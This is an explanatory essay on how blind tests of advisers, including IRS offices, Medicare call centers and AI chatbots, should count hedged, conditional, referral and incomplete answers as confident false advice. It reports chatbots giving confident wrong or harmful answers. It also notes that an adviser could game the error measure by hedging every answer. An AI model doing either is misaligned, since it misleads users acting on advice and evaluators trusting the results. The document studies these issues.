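# How to score hedged, conditional and referral answers in tests for confident false advice

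## What a blind test of an adviser measures, and why the categories matter

A blind test of an adviser checks the quality of its advice. Testers pose as ordinary users, ask questions whose correct answers they already know, and compare the replies with those answers. The adviser can be a clerk at a counter, a telephone help line, a library desk or an AI system. Because the adviser does not know which users are testers, the testers get roughly the same advice as anyone else. They usually report the results as a single accuracy or error rate.

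Many replies don't fit well into either figure. An adviser may say "probably", give different advice for different situations, ask for a fact that the user left out, or send the user to someone else. How testers count such replies can change the published rate a lot. A US test from 2005 is an unusually clear example because the inspectors counted the same visits in three ways and published all three results.

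### One set of visits, three accuracy rates

Between January and April 2005, auditors from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), posed as taxpayers and asked for help with tax law at 50 local IRS offices. *Customer Accuracy at Taxpayer Assistance Centers Showed Little Improvement* (TIGTA, 2005) reports the results. The auditors wrote 46 scenarios, made 104 anonymous visits and asked 196 questions, generally two per visit. They chose the offices by judgment rather than at random, so the results don't generalize to all of the roughly 400 offices.

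The auditors wrote the scenarios so that staff would have to ask questions before answering, which is also how the offices were supposed to work. Staff had a manual of more than 1,000 pages, the Publication Method Guide, with between 9 and 37 questions to ask the taxpayer on each topic. For example, if a parent asks whether she can claim her 19-year-old as a dependent, the employee first has to find out, among other things, whether the child is a citizen or resident, whether the child is married, how much the child earned and how much of the child's support the parent paid.

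Staff answered 129 of the 196 questions correctly and 42 incorrectly. On 5 questions they correctly referred the auditor to a toll-free telephone line. On 16 they incorrectly referred the auditor to a publication, which the IRS did not allow as a substitute for an answer. On the last 4 they provided no service, because the employee had not received the current year's guide or assumed that the auditor lacked the necessary information. Here are the three ways of counting those replies:

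| Reply | Every question counted (TIGTA) | Referrals and refusals left out (IRS preference) | Correct only if staff also followed the required steps (IRS quality system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 129 (66%) | 129 (75%) | 67 (39%) |
| Incorrect | 42 (21%) | 42 (25%) | 104 (61%) |
| Correctly referred | 5 (3%) | – | – |
| Incorrectly referred to a publication | 16 (8%) | – | – |
| Not served | 4 (2%) | – | – |
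| Questions counted | 196 | 171 | 171 |

The 66% and the 75% rest on the same 129 correct answers. The 66% is a share of all 196 questions, while the IRS gets 75% by excluding the 25 questions that ended in a referral or a refusal (5 + 16 + 4), which leaves 171. Excluding them also raises the error rate, because the 42 wrong answers are 21% of the 196 questions asked but 25% of the 171 answered. The 34% of replies that were not correct consist of about 21% that were wrong and 13% that contained no answer.

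The 39% figure keeps the denominator of 171 but uses a stricter standard for "correct." Under the IRS's quality system, an employee had to use the guide or the right publication, discuss the specifics of the topic, ask all the appropriate questions, and then respond to the taxpayer's issue. When TIGTA applied that standard, it reclassified 62 correct replies as incorrect, raising the incorrect total from 42 to 104, or 61% of 171.

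TIGTA argued in *Customer Service at the Taxpayer Assistance Centers Is Improving* (2004) that taxpayers who walk in with a question expect a correct response, so a visit that ends without one is a failure whatever the cause. The IRS replied that referring people elsewhere, or not serving them, is different from failing to give a correct tax-law answer. TIGTA's rate is the chance that a visitor leaves with a correct answer, while the IRS's is the chance that an answer is correct when staff give one. The IRS has a point if the concern is false advice, since a person who leaves without an answer has wasted a trip but has not yet filed a wrong return. TIGTA's method is also hard on staff because even the 5 correct referrals lower the accuracy rate, which would be 68% if they counted as correct answers.

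The case for the strictest standard is that an employee who doesn't ask the required questions is guessing. TIGTA's *Accuracy Rates Have Increased at Taxpayer Assistance Centers* (2004) reports that in the first half of 2003, staff who asked all the questions gave a correct answer 54 times out of 59 (92%), while staff who asked none were correct 9 times out of 29 (31%). A year later the gap was wider, at 87% against 11%, according to TIGTA's *Taxpayer Experience at the Taxpayer Assistance Centers Could Be Improved* (2004). Some of the gap may exist because better employees ask more questions, or because employees ask fewer in harder scenarios. But it is strong evidence that skipping the questions is risky, and a right answer reached without them might well be wrong for the next visitor.

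Still, 61% is a bad estimate of how often these offices gave false advice, because it combines wrong answers with accurate answers that involved procedural errors. In 62 of those 104 cases, the employee gave the auditor the right answer, and a real taxpayer with the same facts would have come to no harm by acting on it. The IRS had designed its quality system to separate the two kinds of error.

The inspectors labelled an answer "correct but incomplete" when an employee answered correctly without asking every required question, and they included these answers in the correct total. Only 10 of the 129 correct answers in 2005 carried the label, so it had little effect on that year's total. It made up a much larger share in the first half of 2002. TIGTA's *Trends in Customer Service in the Taxpayer Assistance Centers* (2002) gave an accuracy rate of 53% for that period, of which 33 points were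 fully correct answers and 19 were correct but incomplete (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

The choice of method affects trends as well as levels. In the first half of 2002, staff referred auditors to a publication on 95 of 470 questions (20%). The IRS then announced zero tolerance for this, and a year later the figure was 10 of 411 (2%). Accuracy over all questions rose from 53% to 71%. Wrong answers barely changed as a share of all questions, going from 27% to 25%, but with referrals and refusals left out, they fell from 34% to 26%. Both calculations are correct. Staff were mostly giving correct answers where they used to refer auditors to a publication, so wrong answers became a smaller share of the answers given, even though their share of all questions was nearly the same.

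By the end of 2004, four accuracy figures were in circulation for roughly the same IRS service, which had a target of 80%. TIGTA had measured 67%, which the IRS recalculated as 75%. The IRS's own quality reviewers reported 86%, and its managers reported 93%. Only the last two figures exceeded the target. The figures differed partly because of the counting rule and partly because different people did the checking. In a document that the inspectors quoted, the IRS conceded that a manager who stands next to an employee may alter the conversation, which is the basic argument for testing blind.

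### Planted questions and answer keys

A planted question is one that testers write and ask while posing as ordinary users. It has to be hard enough to test the adviser. The IRS set up its own team of anonymous visitors in October 2002. Of the 1,239 questions the team asked that fiscal year, 1,157 needed no follow-up from staff, and most of those called for little more than a yes or a no. The team switched to harder scenarios in July 2003, after the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) pointed this out.

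The answer key is the testers' written record, prepared before the test, of which replies count as correct and why. If a question requires the adviser to ask for more information, the key must also contain the user's circumstances. For each scenario, TIGTA's auditors worked out the facts they would need to answer any question an employee might ask, and memorized them before the visit. Some of these are deciding facts, meaning facts about the user's situation that change the correct advice. The size of a scholarship is one, because scholarship money was taxable only if it exceeded the cost of tuition, fees and books. In the first half of 2003, staff failed to ask for the amount on 11 of 18 scholarship questions, and they answered 12 of the 18 incorrectly.

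Without an answer key, testers and users tend to grade advisers on their manner. TIGTA found that a contractor the IRS hired in 2001 to send in mystery shoppers may have recorded wrong answers as accurate because the employee was helpful. More seriously, at least one shopper admitted making false entries, and the IRS ended the contract after paying about $73,000. Taxpayers who filled in comment cards in the first seven months of 2003 gave the offices a satisfaction rate of 87%, while auditors were getting correct answers to 71% of their questions. Fewer than 4% of visitors filled in a card, so this is weak evidence about visitors in general. But even if every visitor had filled one in, they would have been rating the visit before they could know whether the advice was right.

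The key shouldn't be copied from the adviser's own manual, either. In preparing the 2005 test, the auditors followed the steps in the IRS guide for all 46 scenarios and reached the correct answer in 43. The guide contained errors that affected the other three. An employee who followed it on those three would have given false advice and been scored as correct under a key copied from the guide.

### A home sale after a job move

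TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate* (2026), its most recent test, found incorrect answers on 28 of 61 fully assisted visits. One question from that test can illustrate every kind of reply. Some auditors said they had bought a home the year before and then had to sell it to relocate for work, and asked, "Do I have to pay taxes on the sale?" The inspectors note that the correct answer depends on the taxpayer's situation and on replies to a series of further questions.

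The rules are in *Publication 523*, the IRS's guide to the tax on home sales. An owner can generally exclude up to $250,000 of gain from her income ($500,000 for a married couple filing jointly) if she owned the home, and lived in it as her main home, for at least 24 months of the five years before the sale. She also can't have used the exclusion on another home in the previous two years. Someone who bought last year and has already sold fails the 24-month test, and an adviser who checks only that test will say the gain is taxable.

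But owners who fail the test can still get a partial exclusion if they sold mainly because of a change of workplace, a health problem or an unforeseeable event. A job move qualifies if the new workplace is at least 50 miles farther from the home than the old one was. It is easy to forget to subtract the old distance. In an example from the Treasury regulation on eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), an owner lives 35 miles from her office in Philadelphia and takes a temporary assignment in Wilmington, 72 miles from the house. The new workplace is only 37 miles farther, so she does not qualify automatically, but she can still try to show from the circumstances that work was her main reason for selling.

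The short question contains almost none of the facts that these rules need, so the answer key has to supply them. Suppose the following about the user:

- She is unmarried and the only owner. She bought the house and moved in during January 2024, and sold it in January 2025 after exactly 12 months of ownership and residence. It was her only home.
- While she was living there, her employer transferred her from an office 10 miles from the house to one 210 miles from it. She sold because of the transfer.
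- Her gain is $40,000, after selling expenses and after subtracting her adjusted basis (roughly, what she paid for the house plus improvements).
- She has never used the exclusion before and never used the house for business or rental. She did not acquire it in a like-kind exchange (a tax-deferred swap of investment property), and she is not subject to the special tax on certain people who give up US citizenship or long-term residence.

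The new office is 200 miles farther away than the old one, so the partial exclusion applies. The IRS worksheet takes the shortest of three periods: the time she lived in the home during the last five years, the time she owned it, and the time since she last sold a home and used the exclusion. The third does not apply to her and the other two are both 12 months. The worksheet divides this by 24 and multiplies by the full limit:

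$$\$250{,}000 \times \frac{12}{24} = \$125{,}000$$

Her $40,000 gain is below $125,000, so she owes no federal income tax on it. The key therefore gives the answer "no" and the reason. It should also list the likely mistakes. One is to treat the whole $40,000 as taxable because she did not stay for two years. Another, which sounds better informed, is to treat half of it as taxable because she stayed for half the required time. But the fraction reduces the limit, not the share of the gain she can exclude. The key should also list what it leaves out, such as state taxes, and give the year whose rules it uses, since tax law changes.

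Several of the listed facts are deciding facts. If she had lived there for only three months, the limit would be $31,250 and she would owe tax on $8,750. If she had moved because she disliked the neighborhood, the whole $40,000 would probably be taxable.

### The kinds of reply

The table defines each kind of reply and gives an invented sample of each. In the first four samples, the user has told the adviser everything in the key. In the others, she has asked only the inspectors' short question.

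| Kind of reply | Definition | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Advice that agrees with the answer key on the point the user will act on | "No. You sold because of a distant job transfer, so you can exclude up to $125,000, and your gain is only $40,000." |
| Confident error | False advice on a point that matters to the user's action, without a qualification that would alert her to the risk | "Yes. You didn't live there for two years, so the full $40,000 is taxable." |
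| Hedged error | A reply whose main advice is false but which carries a qualification at the point where it is false | "You'll probably owe tax on the $40,000, but I'm not sure whether a job transfer gets you around the two-year rule." |
| Needless hedge | A qualification on a correct answer that neither the evidence nor the stated facts call for | "You shouldn't owe anything, though it's hard to say whether a transfer 200 miles away counts as a work move." |
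| Conditional answer | Different advice for different values of a deciding fact | "If the new job is at least 50 miles farther from the house than the old one, you can exclude some or all of the gain. If it isn't, and you had no other qualifying reason to sell, the gain is taxable." |
| Request for missing facts | A reply that asks the user for deciding facts before advising | "How long did you own and live in the house, how far is it from your old and new jobs, and what was your gain?" |
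| Referral | A reply that directs the user to a professional, an official body or another source | "I can't work that out here. Call the IRS tax-law line and ask about the partial exclusion for job moves." |
| Non-answer | A reply that gives no advice, asks nothing useful and refers the user nowhere useful | "Taxes on home sales can be complicated, and everyone's situation is different." |

Two further terms describe wording and have no row in the table. A hedge lowers the speaker's commitment to a particular claim, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". A general disclaimer is a standard warning that applies to the whole reply, such as "I can make mistakes". An adviser can add one to any reply in the table.

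The rows describe the answer the user receives, not how the adviser reached it. A bare "no" to the short question matches the key because this user's facts happen to make it true. An adviser who says "no" to everyone would also say it to the owner who disliked the neighborhood, and would be wrong. The IRS's quality system was meant to catch this problem when it lowered the 75% figure to 39%. A tester can also catch it, without marking true advice "incorrect", by recording separately whether the adviser knew enough to answer.

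TIGTA's categories in 2005 were coarser than these. "Not served" covers roughly what the table calls a non-answer, and the two kinds of referral differ in whether staff were right to refer. TIGTA had no category for hedges. One employee might have told the home seller flatly that she owed tax on $40,000, and another might have said that she probably did but should check whether the transfer made a difference. TIGTA would have counted both replies as "incorrect", although only the second gives her a reason to look into it before she pays. The published figures don't show how many of the 42 wrong answers came with such a warning.

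## Confident error: what makes false advice count as confident

A reply is a confident error if its advice is false, the false part matters to what the user would do, and the reply doesn't warn about that part. Replies that are hard to classify usually meet two of these conditions and fail, or arguably fail, the other.

### Unsettled questions

It is usually easy to check whether advice is false by comparing it with the answer key. If an adviser tells the home seller flatly that she owes nothing, the advice matters to her and carries no warning, but it is true, so it isn't an error.

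Confident error is harder to identify when the law itself is unsettled. Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, gives the example of Oliver, who has trouble breathing after a stroke. When wildfire smoke reaches his city, his doctor strongly recommends that he stay elsewhere until the air improves. He sees no doctor while he is away. Case law leaves it somewhat uncertain whether he can deduct the trip as a medical expense, but a reader of the IRS's guidance wouldn't know that. The IRS's publication on medical expenses rules out deducting trips taken merely for a change in environment or for general health, even on a doctor's advice. Its online question-and-answer tool, the Interactive Tax Assistant, can lead Oliver to an equally definite "not deductible". Cauble gave survey respondents a case like Oliver's. Of the 176 who read the publication, 77% concluded that he couldn't deduct the trip,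 as did 53% of the 174 who went through the tool's questions.

A flat "no" matters to Oliver and comes without a warning, but a tester can't show that it is false, since a court might agree with it. The tester can only fault the implied claim that the law is clear. The answer key for such a question should therefore say "unsettled", and testers should record flat answers as overstated, not as confident errors.

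An overstated answer can still cost the person who relies on it money. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) imagine a car salesman who asks the Interactive Tax Assistant whether he can deduct the cost of an MBA. The tool asks him a series of yes-or-no questions and then gives an unequivocal yes, although courts had allowed the deduction in some cases and denied it in others. The answer does not bind the IRS if it challenges his return. The tool is also not on the list of authorities that a taxpayer can use to show a "reasonable basis" for a deduction and so avoid a negligence penalty.

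The same two law professors had earlier coined the word "simplexity" for clear official explanations that don't mention the complexity of the underlying law. *Simplexity* (Blank and Osofsky, 2017) describes a trade-off between stating the law accurately and making it understandable. According to UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain*, they now propose that agencies indicate when the law is unsettled or has recently changed. An adviser who did this would do badly on a test whose key allowed only "yes" or "no".

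### False details that change nothing

Suppose an adviser tells the home seller that she can exclude up to $100,000 and therefore owes nothing on her $40,000 gain. The real limit is $125,000. The reply contains a false figure and no warning, but she files the same return either way, so this isn't a confident error. The same false limit would be a confident error for a seller with the same history and a $120,000 gain, because she would pay tax on $20,000 that she could have excluded.

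Emma, the chatbot on the US Citizenship and Immigration Services website, made a similar mistake. It said that the purpose of visas for the fiancés of US citizens was to speed up the immigration process. As Blank and Osofsky explain, the visa gets a fiancé into the country sooner, but the wait for a permanent visa can still last months or years. They consider the simplification relatively benign, because users probably care most about when they will be together. That seems right for most couples, but the error would matter more to a couple choosing a route by how soon it leads to permanent residence. So the key needs to include the decision the user faces, as well as the facts of her situation.

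### Warnings in the wrong place

In the earlier table's hedged error, the advice is false and it matters, but the adviser is wrong about whether a job transfer gets the seller around the two-year rule and expresses doubt on that same point. If the adviser instead says, "You owe tax on the full $40,000, though I'm not sure what rate applies," the reply is a confident error despite the hedge, because the seller would look up the rate and pay. The same false advice with a general disclaimer is also a confident error, because "I can make mistakes" gives her no reason to doubt this claim more than any other.

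A reply with a correction further down is harder to score. Cauble points out that the Interactive Tax Assistant's favorable answer on MBA costs is followed by a statement that employees can no longer deduct education expenses under the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act. For an employee, this overrides the answer above it. Cauble calls the arrangement "a recipe for misleading taxpayers". The correction is true and specific, and a careful reader might catch it. But he has to notice that it cancels the yes he just received after answering a series of questions about his own situation. Testers should probably accept a correction as a warning only if it makes clear that the user's own answer has changed. By that standard this reply is a confident error, though reasonable testers could disagree.

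### Plain statements

Many false replies, such as "Yes, the $40,000 is taxable," contain neither a hedge nor an expression of certainty. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, classify hedges such as "I think" as weakeners and expressions of certainty such as "undoubtedly" as strengtheners. Testers need a rule for whether a statement with neither counts as confident.

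The choice of rule makes an enormous difference in a recent experiment. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested five open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 27B. They put 142 factual questions to each model in late May 2026, with an instruction to answer accurately and concisely. Of these, 78 covered general knowledge and 64 came from specialist areas such as clinical knowledge. Every question had a full version and a reduced version, which left out the main person or thing that the question was about but kept the same answer key. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" (When the models did answer a reduced version, they were wrong more often.)

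Two of the researchers scored the 1,420 replies. They didn't count a reply as an answer if it only asked for clarification or declined. They coded the wording of the rest at three levels, which they called assertive, qualified and hedged. The published figures imply 1,169 answers, of which 518 were wrong:

| Wording of the wrong answer | Typical markers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphatic ("assertive") | "definitely" | 11 | 2.1% |
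| Plain or mildly qualified ("qualified") | no marker, "likely", "generally" | 379 | 73.2% |
| Hedged | "I think", "might" | 128 | 24.7% |

Only 2% of the wrong answers were confident if the term covers just emphatic answers, but 75% were if it also covers plain and mildly qualified ones. As a share of all 1,420 replies, confident wrong answers rise from under 1% to about 27% under the broader rule. The models also differ more under that rule, with 61% of wrong answers counted as confident for Gemma 4 31B and over 82% for Nemotron 3 Super.

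There is an argument for counting only emphatic answers as confident. A plain sentence is the default way to answer a question, especially after an instruction to be concise, and its wording doesn't show how sure the speaker is. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), reviewing the linguistic research, notes that people also choose their wording for social reasons, such as hedging to be polite or strengthening a statement to persuade. On this view, calling a plain statement "confident" assumes a certainty that its wording doesn't show. It also ignores that a wrong answer is worse when the adviser adds "definitely".

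Whether false guidance counts as confident depends on what the user has been given to act on, not on the adviser's state of mind. People can be sure of what they have read without seeing the word "definitely". *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* (Cauble, 2026) reports a survey of 2,191 US adults who were shown text from IRS publications, output from the Interactive Tax Assistant, or an invented help-line conversation modeled on that tool. Across twelve groups, 29% to 95% came away with a mistaken or potentially mistaken reading of tax law. Of those people, 53% to 75% were "very" or "extremely" confident in their reading. In the two cases where the guidance could seem too generous, 41% and 48% predicted that a taxpayer who relied on it would face no penalties.

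The survey didn't test the emphatic-only rule directly. Cauble did not compare plain wording with emphatic wording, respondents were judging an imaginary taxpayer's case, and the IRS's name may have added to their confidence. Still, the survey makes the rule hard to defend as a measure of whether users get a warning. The rule is also easy to game, because an adviser could stop saying "definitely", give the same false advice, and bring its measured rate of confident error close to zero.

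According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, confident speakers lose credibility when they prove inaccurate. But users can only discount an adviser for errors they discover. Someone who pays tax she didn't owe may never learn of the mistake, or may learn of it too late to amend her return.

A plain false statement should count as confident, with emphatic ones recorded as a subset. Mildly qualified answers need their own code. In experiments with human participants, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024, *Relying on the Unreliable*) found that people varied greatly in whether they relied on answers worded between certainty and uncertainty. A "likely" on the false claim itself is a weak hedge, because it lowers the speaker's commitment to the claim.

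The 75% figure is a ceiling under the rule proposed here, because Sadi and colleagues put "likely" in the same category as plain statements. They say that "unhedged" in their results means only "not coded hedged". The true share is between 2% and 75%, and probably much nearer 75% if most of the middle category consisted of plain sentences. They have released the replies and labels, so anyone could recode them to find out. The experiment also measures only unhedged falsehood, which is one part of confident false advice. Most of its questions test knowledge rather than ask for advice, and a wrong answer about Geronimo's tribe wouldn't change what most people do.

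### Incomplete answers

An adviser can also mislead by leaving something out. *Medicare Part D* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, describes one of the few blind tests that put incomplete answers in a separate category. In March 2006, GAO staff posing as relatives of beneficiaries phoned 10 of the largest companies offering prescription drug plans under Medicare, the federal health insurance program that mainly covers older people. They made 900 calls, each to ask one of five questions, and reached a representative on 864.

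For four of the questions, GAO classed a reply as accurate and complete if it had both required elements, incomplete if it had one and inaccurate if it had neither. The remaining question had only one element, so a reply to it couldn't be incomplete. If a representative didn't know or couldn't answer, GAO recorded "no answer provided". Representatives gave accurate and complete answers on 34% of the calls, incomplete answers on 29% and no answer on 15%, which leaves about 22% inaccurate. The call centers were therefore right 34% of the time if incomplete answers count as wrong, or 63% if they count as right.

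Neither figure measures false advice well, because GAO's middle category includes both harmless gaps and serious errors. In one scenario, the caller asked which of the company's plans would cost the least over a year for a mother-in-law who took eight drugs, and how much it would cost. On about 50 calls, the representative named the right plan but gave either a wrong cost or none. The cost was wrong on 23 of these calls, almost always too low, and on 11 of them it was too low by more than $1,000.

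A representative who names the right plan and admits that he can't calculate the cost has given true, partial advice, and the caller knows what is missing. A quote that is $1,000 too low is false advice about cost. It could easily lead the family to choose this company over a competitor or to budget too little, though it might not affect their choice among the company's own plans, since the representative did pick the cheapest one. The quote is a confident error unless the representative warned that the figure was uncertain. GAO does not report how the representatives worded their quotes.

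Another caller asked whether a grandfather would have to pay full price for drugs his plan didn't cover or had other options. GAO's key listed two options, switching to a covered drug and asking the plan for an exception. Half of the representatives mentioned only one, usually the exception. "He can ask for an exception" is true and helps the grandfather. Many of the representatives who mentioned neither option said his only option was to pay full price, which is false. "He'll have to ask for an exception" sounds like the true reply, but it is false because it rules out switching drugs.

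The agency that runs Medicare objected that GAO had not accepted other reasonable answers, arguing that plans were covering every eligible drug at the time of the calls. GAO replied that this coverage was temporary, generally 30 days from enrollment, and was meant to give people time to pursue the two options in the answer key. GAO was right to want both options in a complete answer. But under its scoring rule, a representative who mentioned only the temporary coverage would have been scored "inaccurate" for meeting none of the criteria, even though the answer was true. Testers who want to count false advice have to check what the adviser claimed as well as which listed items are missing.

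As a workable test, leaving out a condition makes advice false if this user would make a mistake by acting on the reply as given, and would act differently if she knew the condition. The reply "You moved for work, so you get a partial exclusion" omits the 50-mile rule. The omission does no harm to the home seller, whose new office is 200 miles farther away. But for the Philadelphia owner, whose temporary workplace was only 37 miles farther, the reply is an unqualified promise of an exclusion she might not get.

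The choice of planted user therefore affects how many errors a test finds. The Interactive Tax Assistant treats the cost of artificial teeth as a deductible medical expense. That answer is right for an ordinary patient but wrong for an aspiring model who gets them purely for looks, an example from Blank and Osofsky that Cauble discusses. Blank and Osofsky suspect that the IRS accepts wrong answers for some taxpayers to have a simple tool that is right for most. A test would find no error here if every planted user were an ordinary patient, and an error every time if every one were an aspiring model. Neither result would be a good estimate of the error rate for the public, so testers should report how many of their planted users fall under an exception.

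Sometimes the missing fact concerns a consequence that the user didn't ask about. Blank and Osofsky asked Emma whether permanent residents can leave the United States for eight months. Emma replied that they are free to travel and that trips of less than a year usually don't affect permanent resident status. That is true, but an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence that an applicant needs for citizenship. That information was on another page, which the user would reach only by following a link that didn't look important and then reading further. The question doesn't show whether the user plans to apply for citizenship, so the score depends on the person described in the answer key. The reply is correct for someone who only wants to keep her permanent residence, but it is a confident error for someone who intends to apply for citizenship soon, because the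 warning on the other page isn't part of the reply and "usually" qualifies only the claim about permanent resident status.

A missing emergency warning in medical advice will often meet this test. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a journal editorial, describes a study in which chatbots left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage. A woman with symptoms could follow such a reply exactly and still not get help in time.

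Other testers define incorrect answers differently. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, which compares chatbots with other sources of advice on weight-loss surgery, counts an answer as "incorrect" if it is inaccurate or lacks key information. TIGTA counted a right answer as correct even if the employee had skipped required questions. A reader can't compare error rates from tests like these without knowing the definitions.

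### Severity of harm

Some medical evaluations start from harm instead of falsity. A prominent example is an audit in BMJ Open by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues. They called a response problematic if a lay user who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly be led to a potentially ineffective treatment or to harm, as BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains. They gave each of five chatbots 50 prompts about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the responses, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Of the 250 responses, 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

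These numbers come from old models. The researchers ran the test in February 2025, and *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2, the oldest of which dates from November 2022. The researchers also wrote the prompts to push the chatbots toward misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are. The audit is now more useful as an example of a scoring method than as evidence about current chatbots.

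Unlike the three-part definition, the method can count a response as problematic even if it contains no false sentence, for instance when it gives scientific and unscientific claims equal weight. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) reports that Tiller found elements of such false balance in an answer from Grok about COVID-19 and vaccines. Counting these responses is a strength of the harm-based approach, since a reader could well skip a vaccine after reading sentences that are each accurate. The grades also don't isolate confident errors. In a separate finding about tone, the researchers found that the chatbots answered with confidence and few caveats throughout, but the headline 49.6% doesn't measure how many problematic answers lacked a warning.

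It is also easy to lose track of what a severity figure is a share of. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that Tiller considered 1 in 5 of the wrong answers dangerous. In the published results, about 1 in 5 of *all* answers were highly problematic, or about 2 in 5 of the problematic ones.

The threshold for harm can matter as much as the rule for plain statements. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined newer chatbots' answers about a wrist injury. Of 44 responses, 8 (18%) contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarizes an earlier study of four chatbots by Draelos and colleagues, in which 22% to 43% of responses were problematic, depending on the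 chatbot, but only 5% to 13% were unsafe.

It is better to decide first whether a reply is a confident error and then grade how much harm it could do. If the count ignores severity, a home seller who overpays her tax and a parent who follows a chatbot's advice to give an infant water each add one error, though the second is far worse. But if the definition required a minimum level of harm, it would exclude the seller, even though she lost money by following advice that gave her no reason to doubt it. Grading harm separately keeps both errors in the count and lets readers who care only about dangerous advice see how much of it there was.

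## Hedges on wrong answers and on right ones

A hedge can protect someone from false advice, but it can also lead them to ignore correct advice. The effect depends partly on whether the hedge refers to a single claim, the range of situations the answer covers, the adviser's competence, or the whole reply.

### What a qualification refers to

Suppose an adviser who has all of the home seller's facts falsely tells her, "The full $40,000 is taxable," and then adds a qualification. The table lists some possible qualifications and what she would probably check after reading each one.

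| Refers to | Added words | What a careful seller would check |
|---|---|---|
| The false claim | "I'm not sure whether a job transfer gets you around the two-year rule, though." | Whether her transfer changes the answer |
| A different claim | "Do make sure you've counted all your improvements to the house." | Her $40,000 figure |
| The scope of the answer | "That's the federal tax. Your state may have its own rules." | State tax |
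| The adviser's competence | "I'm not a tax specialist." | Perhaps everything, perhaps nothing |
| The whole reply (general disclaimer) | "I can make mistakes, so check important information." | Perhaps everything, perhaps nothing |

Only the doubt about the transfer points her directly to the mistake. The remark about state tax is true, and a good adviser might well include it, but it would lead her to read her state's rules and she would still overpay her federal tax.

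A scope qualification can work better if it mentions the rule that the adviser got wrong. The IRS's *Topic no. 701, Sale of your home*, a short summary of the rules, introduces the two-year rule with "in general" and never mentions the partial exclusion. Those words probably wouldn't stop someone who lived in her home for 12 months from concluding that she owes tax. But the same passage refers readers to Publication 523 for "exceptions to the two-year rule". She fails that rule, so if she reads carefully, she has a good reason to look there.

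Remarks about competence are harder to interpret. "I'm not a tax specialist" is informative if a clerk says it only when a question is beyond him, but it is a general disclaimer if he says it to everyone. A tester can't tell which it is from one reply, and would need to ask the same clerk several questions.

### Should a hedge excuse a wrong answer?

One possible rule is that any hedge takes a wrong answer out of the confident category. The best argument for this rule is that an adviser has no incentive to admit doubt if testers score "I think it's taxable, but I'm not sure" the same as "It's taxable." The rule is also easy to apply, since raters only have to look for hedging words, not guess how a user would react.

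There is some evidence that even a simple hedge helps. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarizes a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when those answers began "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

Under the any-hedge rule, an adviser could avoid being scored as confidently wrong by hedging every answer. A third of the answers collected by Sadi and colleagues were wrong and unhedged. If the models had put "I think" in front of every answer, the measured rate of confident error would have fallen from 33% to zero, even though the same answers would still have been wrong.

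The opposite rule ignores hedges and scores only the answer given. Sadi and colleagues do this when they judge correctness, marking a reply that offers one or more candidate answers right or wrong on its content, however tentative the wording. The argument for this rule is that the user eventually has to act. The home seller must file a return, and if the only answer she has is "I think it's taxable," she may well pay the tax.

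An experiment on AI advice in general supports this worry, although it didn't test hedges. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants without access to AI advice suspended judgment about 17% of the time. With advice available, the rate was about 1%, even though participants were still free to decline. People apparently tend to use an answer once they have one.

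But the commitment rule counts a wrong answer as wrong whether the adviser hedged it or stated it flatly. That is fine for an overall error rate but a poor way to measure *confident* error. An adviser who says exactly where his doubt lies, unlike one who is flatly wrong, gives the seller a good chance of finding the partial exclusion before she pays.

### Hedges that give a real warning

Under a rule between the two extremes, a false answer counts as confident unless it has a hedge that is specific, appears at the false claim, and would change what a reasonable reader does. The table's hedge about the transfer easily meets all three conditions, but a general disclaimer does not.

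**"I'm not sure, but the full $40,000 is taxable"** should pass. It doesn't explain the doubt, but it makes only one claim, so the seller knows which claim is doubtful. The 2024 experiment also suggests that such wording affects people. The same "I'm not sure, but" at the top of a ten-paragraph guide to selling a house should fail. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that readers of a long AI response still have to work out which uncertain parts deserve attention and what to do about them. A hedge should therefore count as specific if the reader can tell which claim is in doubt, whether or not the adviser explains why.

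**"I may have miscounted your months in the house, but the full $40,000 is taxable."** The doubt is specific and affects the false conclusion. But the adviser counted correctly and overlooked the transfer, so the seller would recount, get 12 months, and become more sure that she owes the tax. A hedge has to cover the faulty step in the reasoning, so this reply is still a confident error.

The answer "The $40,000 is probably taxable, so set the money aside and pay it in April" hedges in the right place, but then tells the person asking to act as if there were no doubt. Most readers would pay. Without that instruction, the answer would go under the separate code for mildly qualified answers.

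Reasonable testers could disagree about the answer "The $40,000 is taxable unless an exception applies." A seller who has never heard of any exceptions may not know what to look for, or may assume they are for unusual people. If the adviser had said "unless the exception for people who move for work applies," the seller would have recognized her situation and checked.

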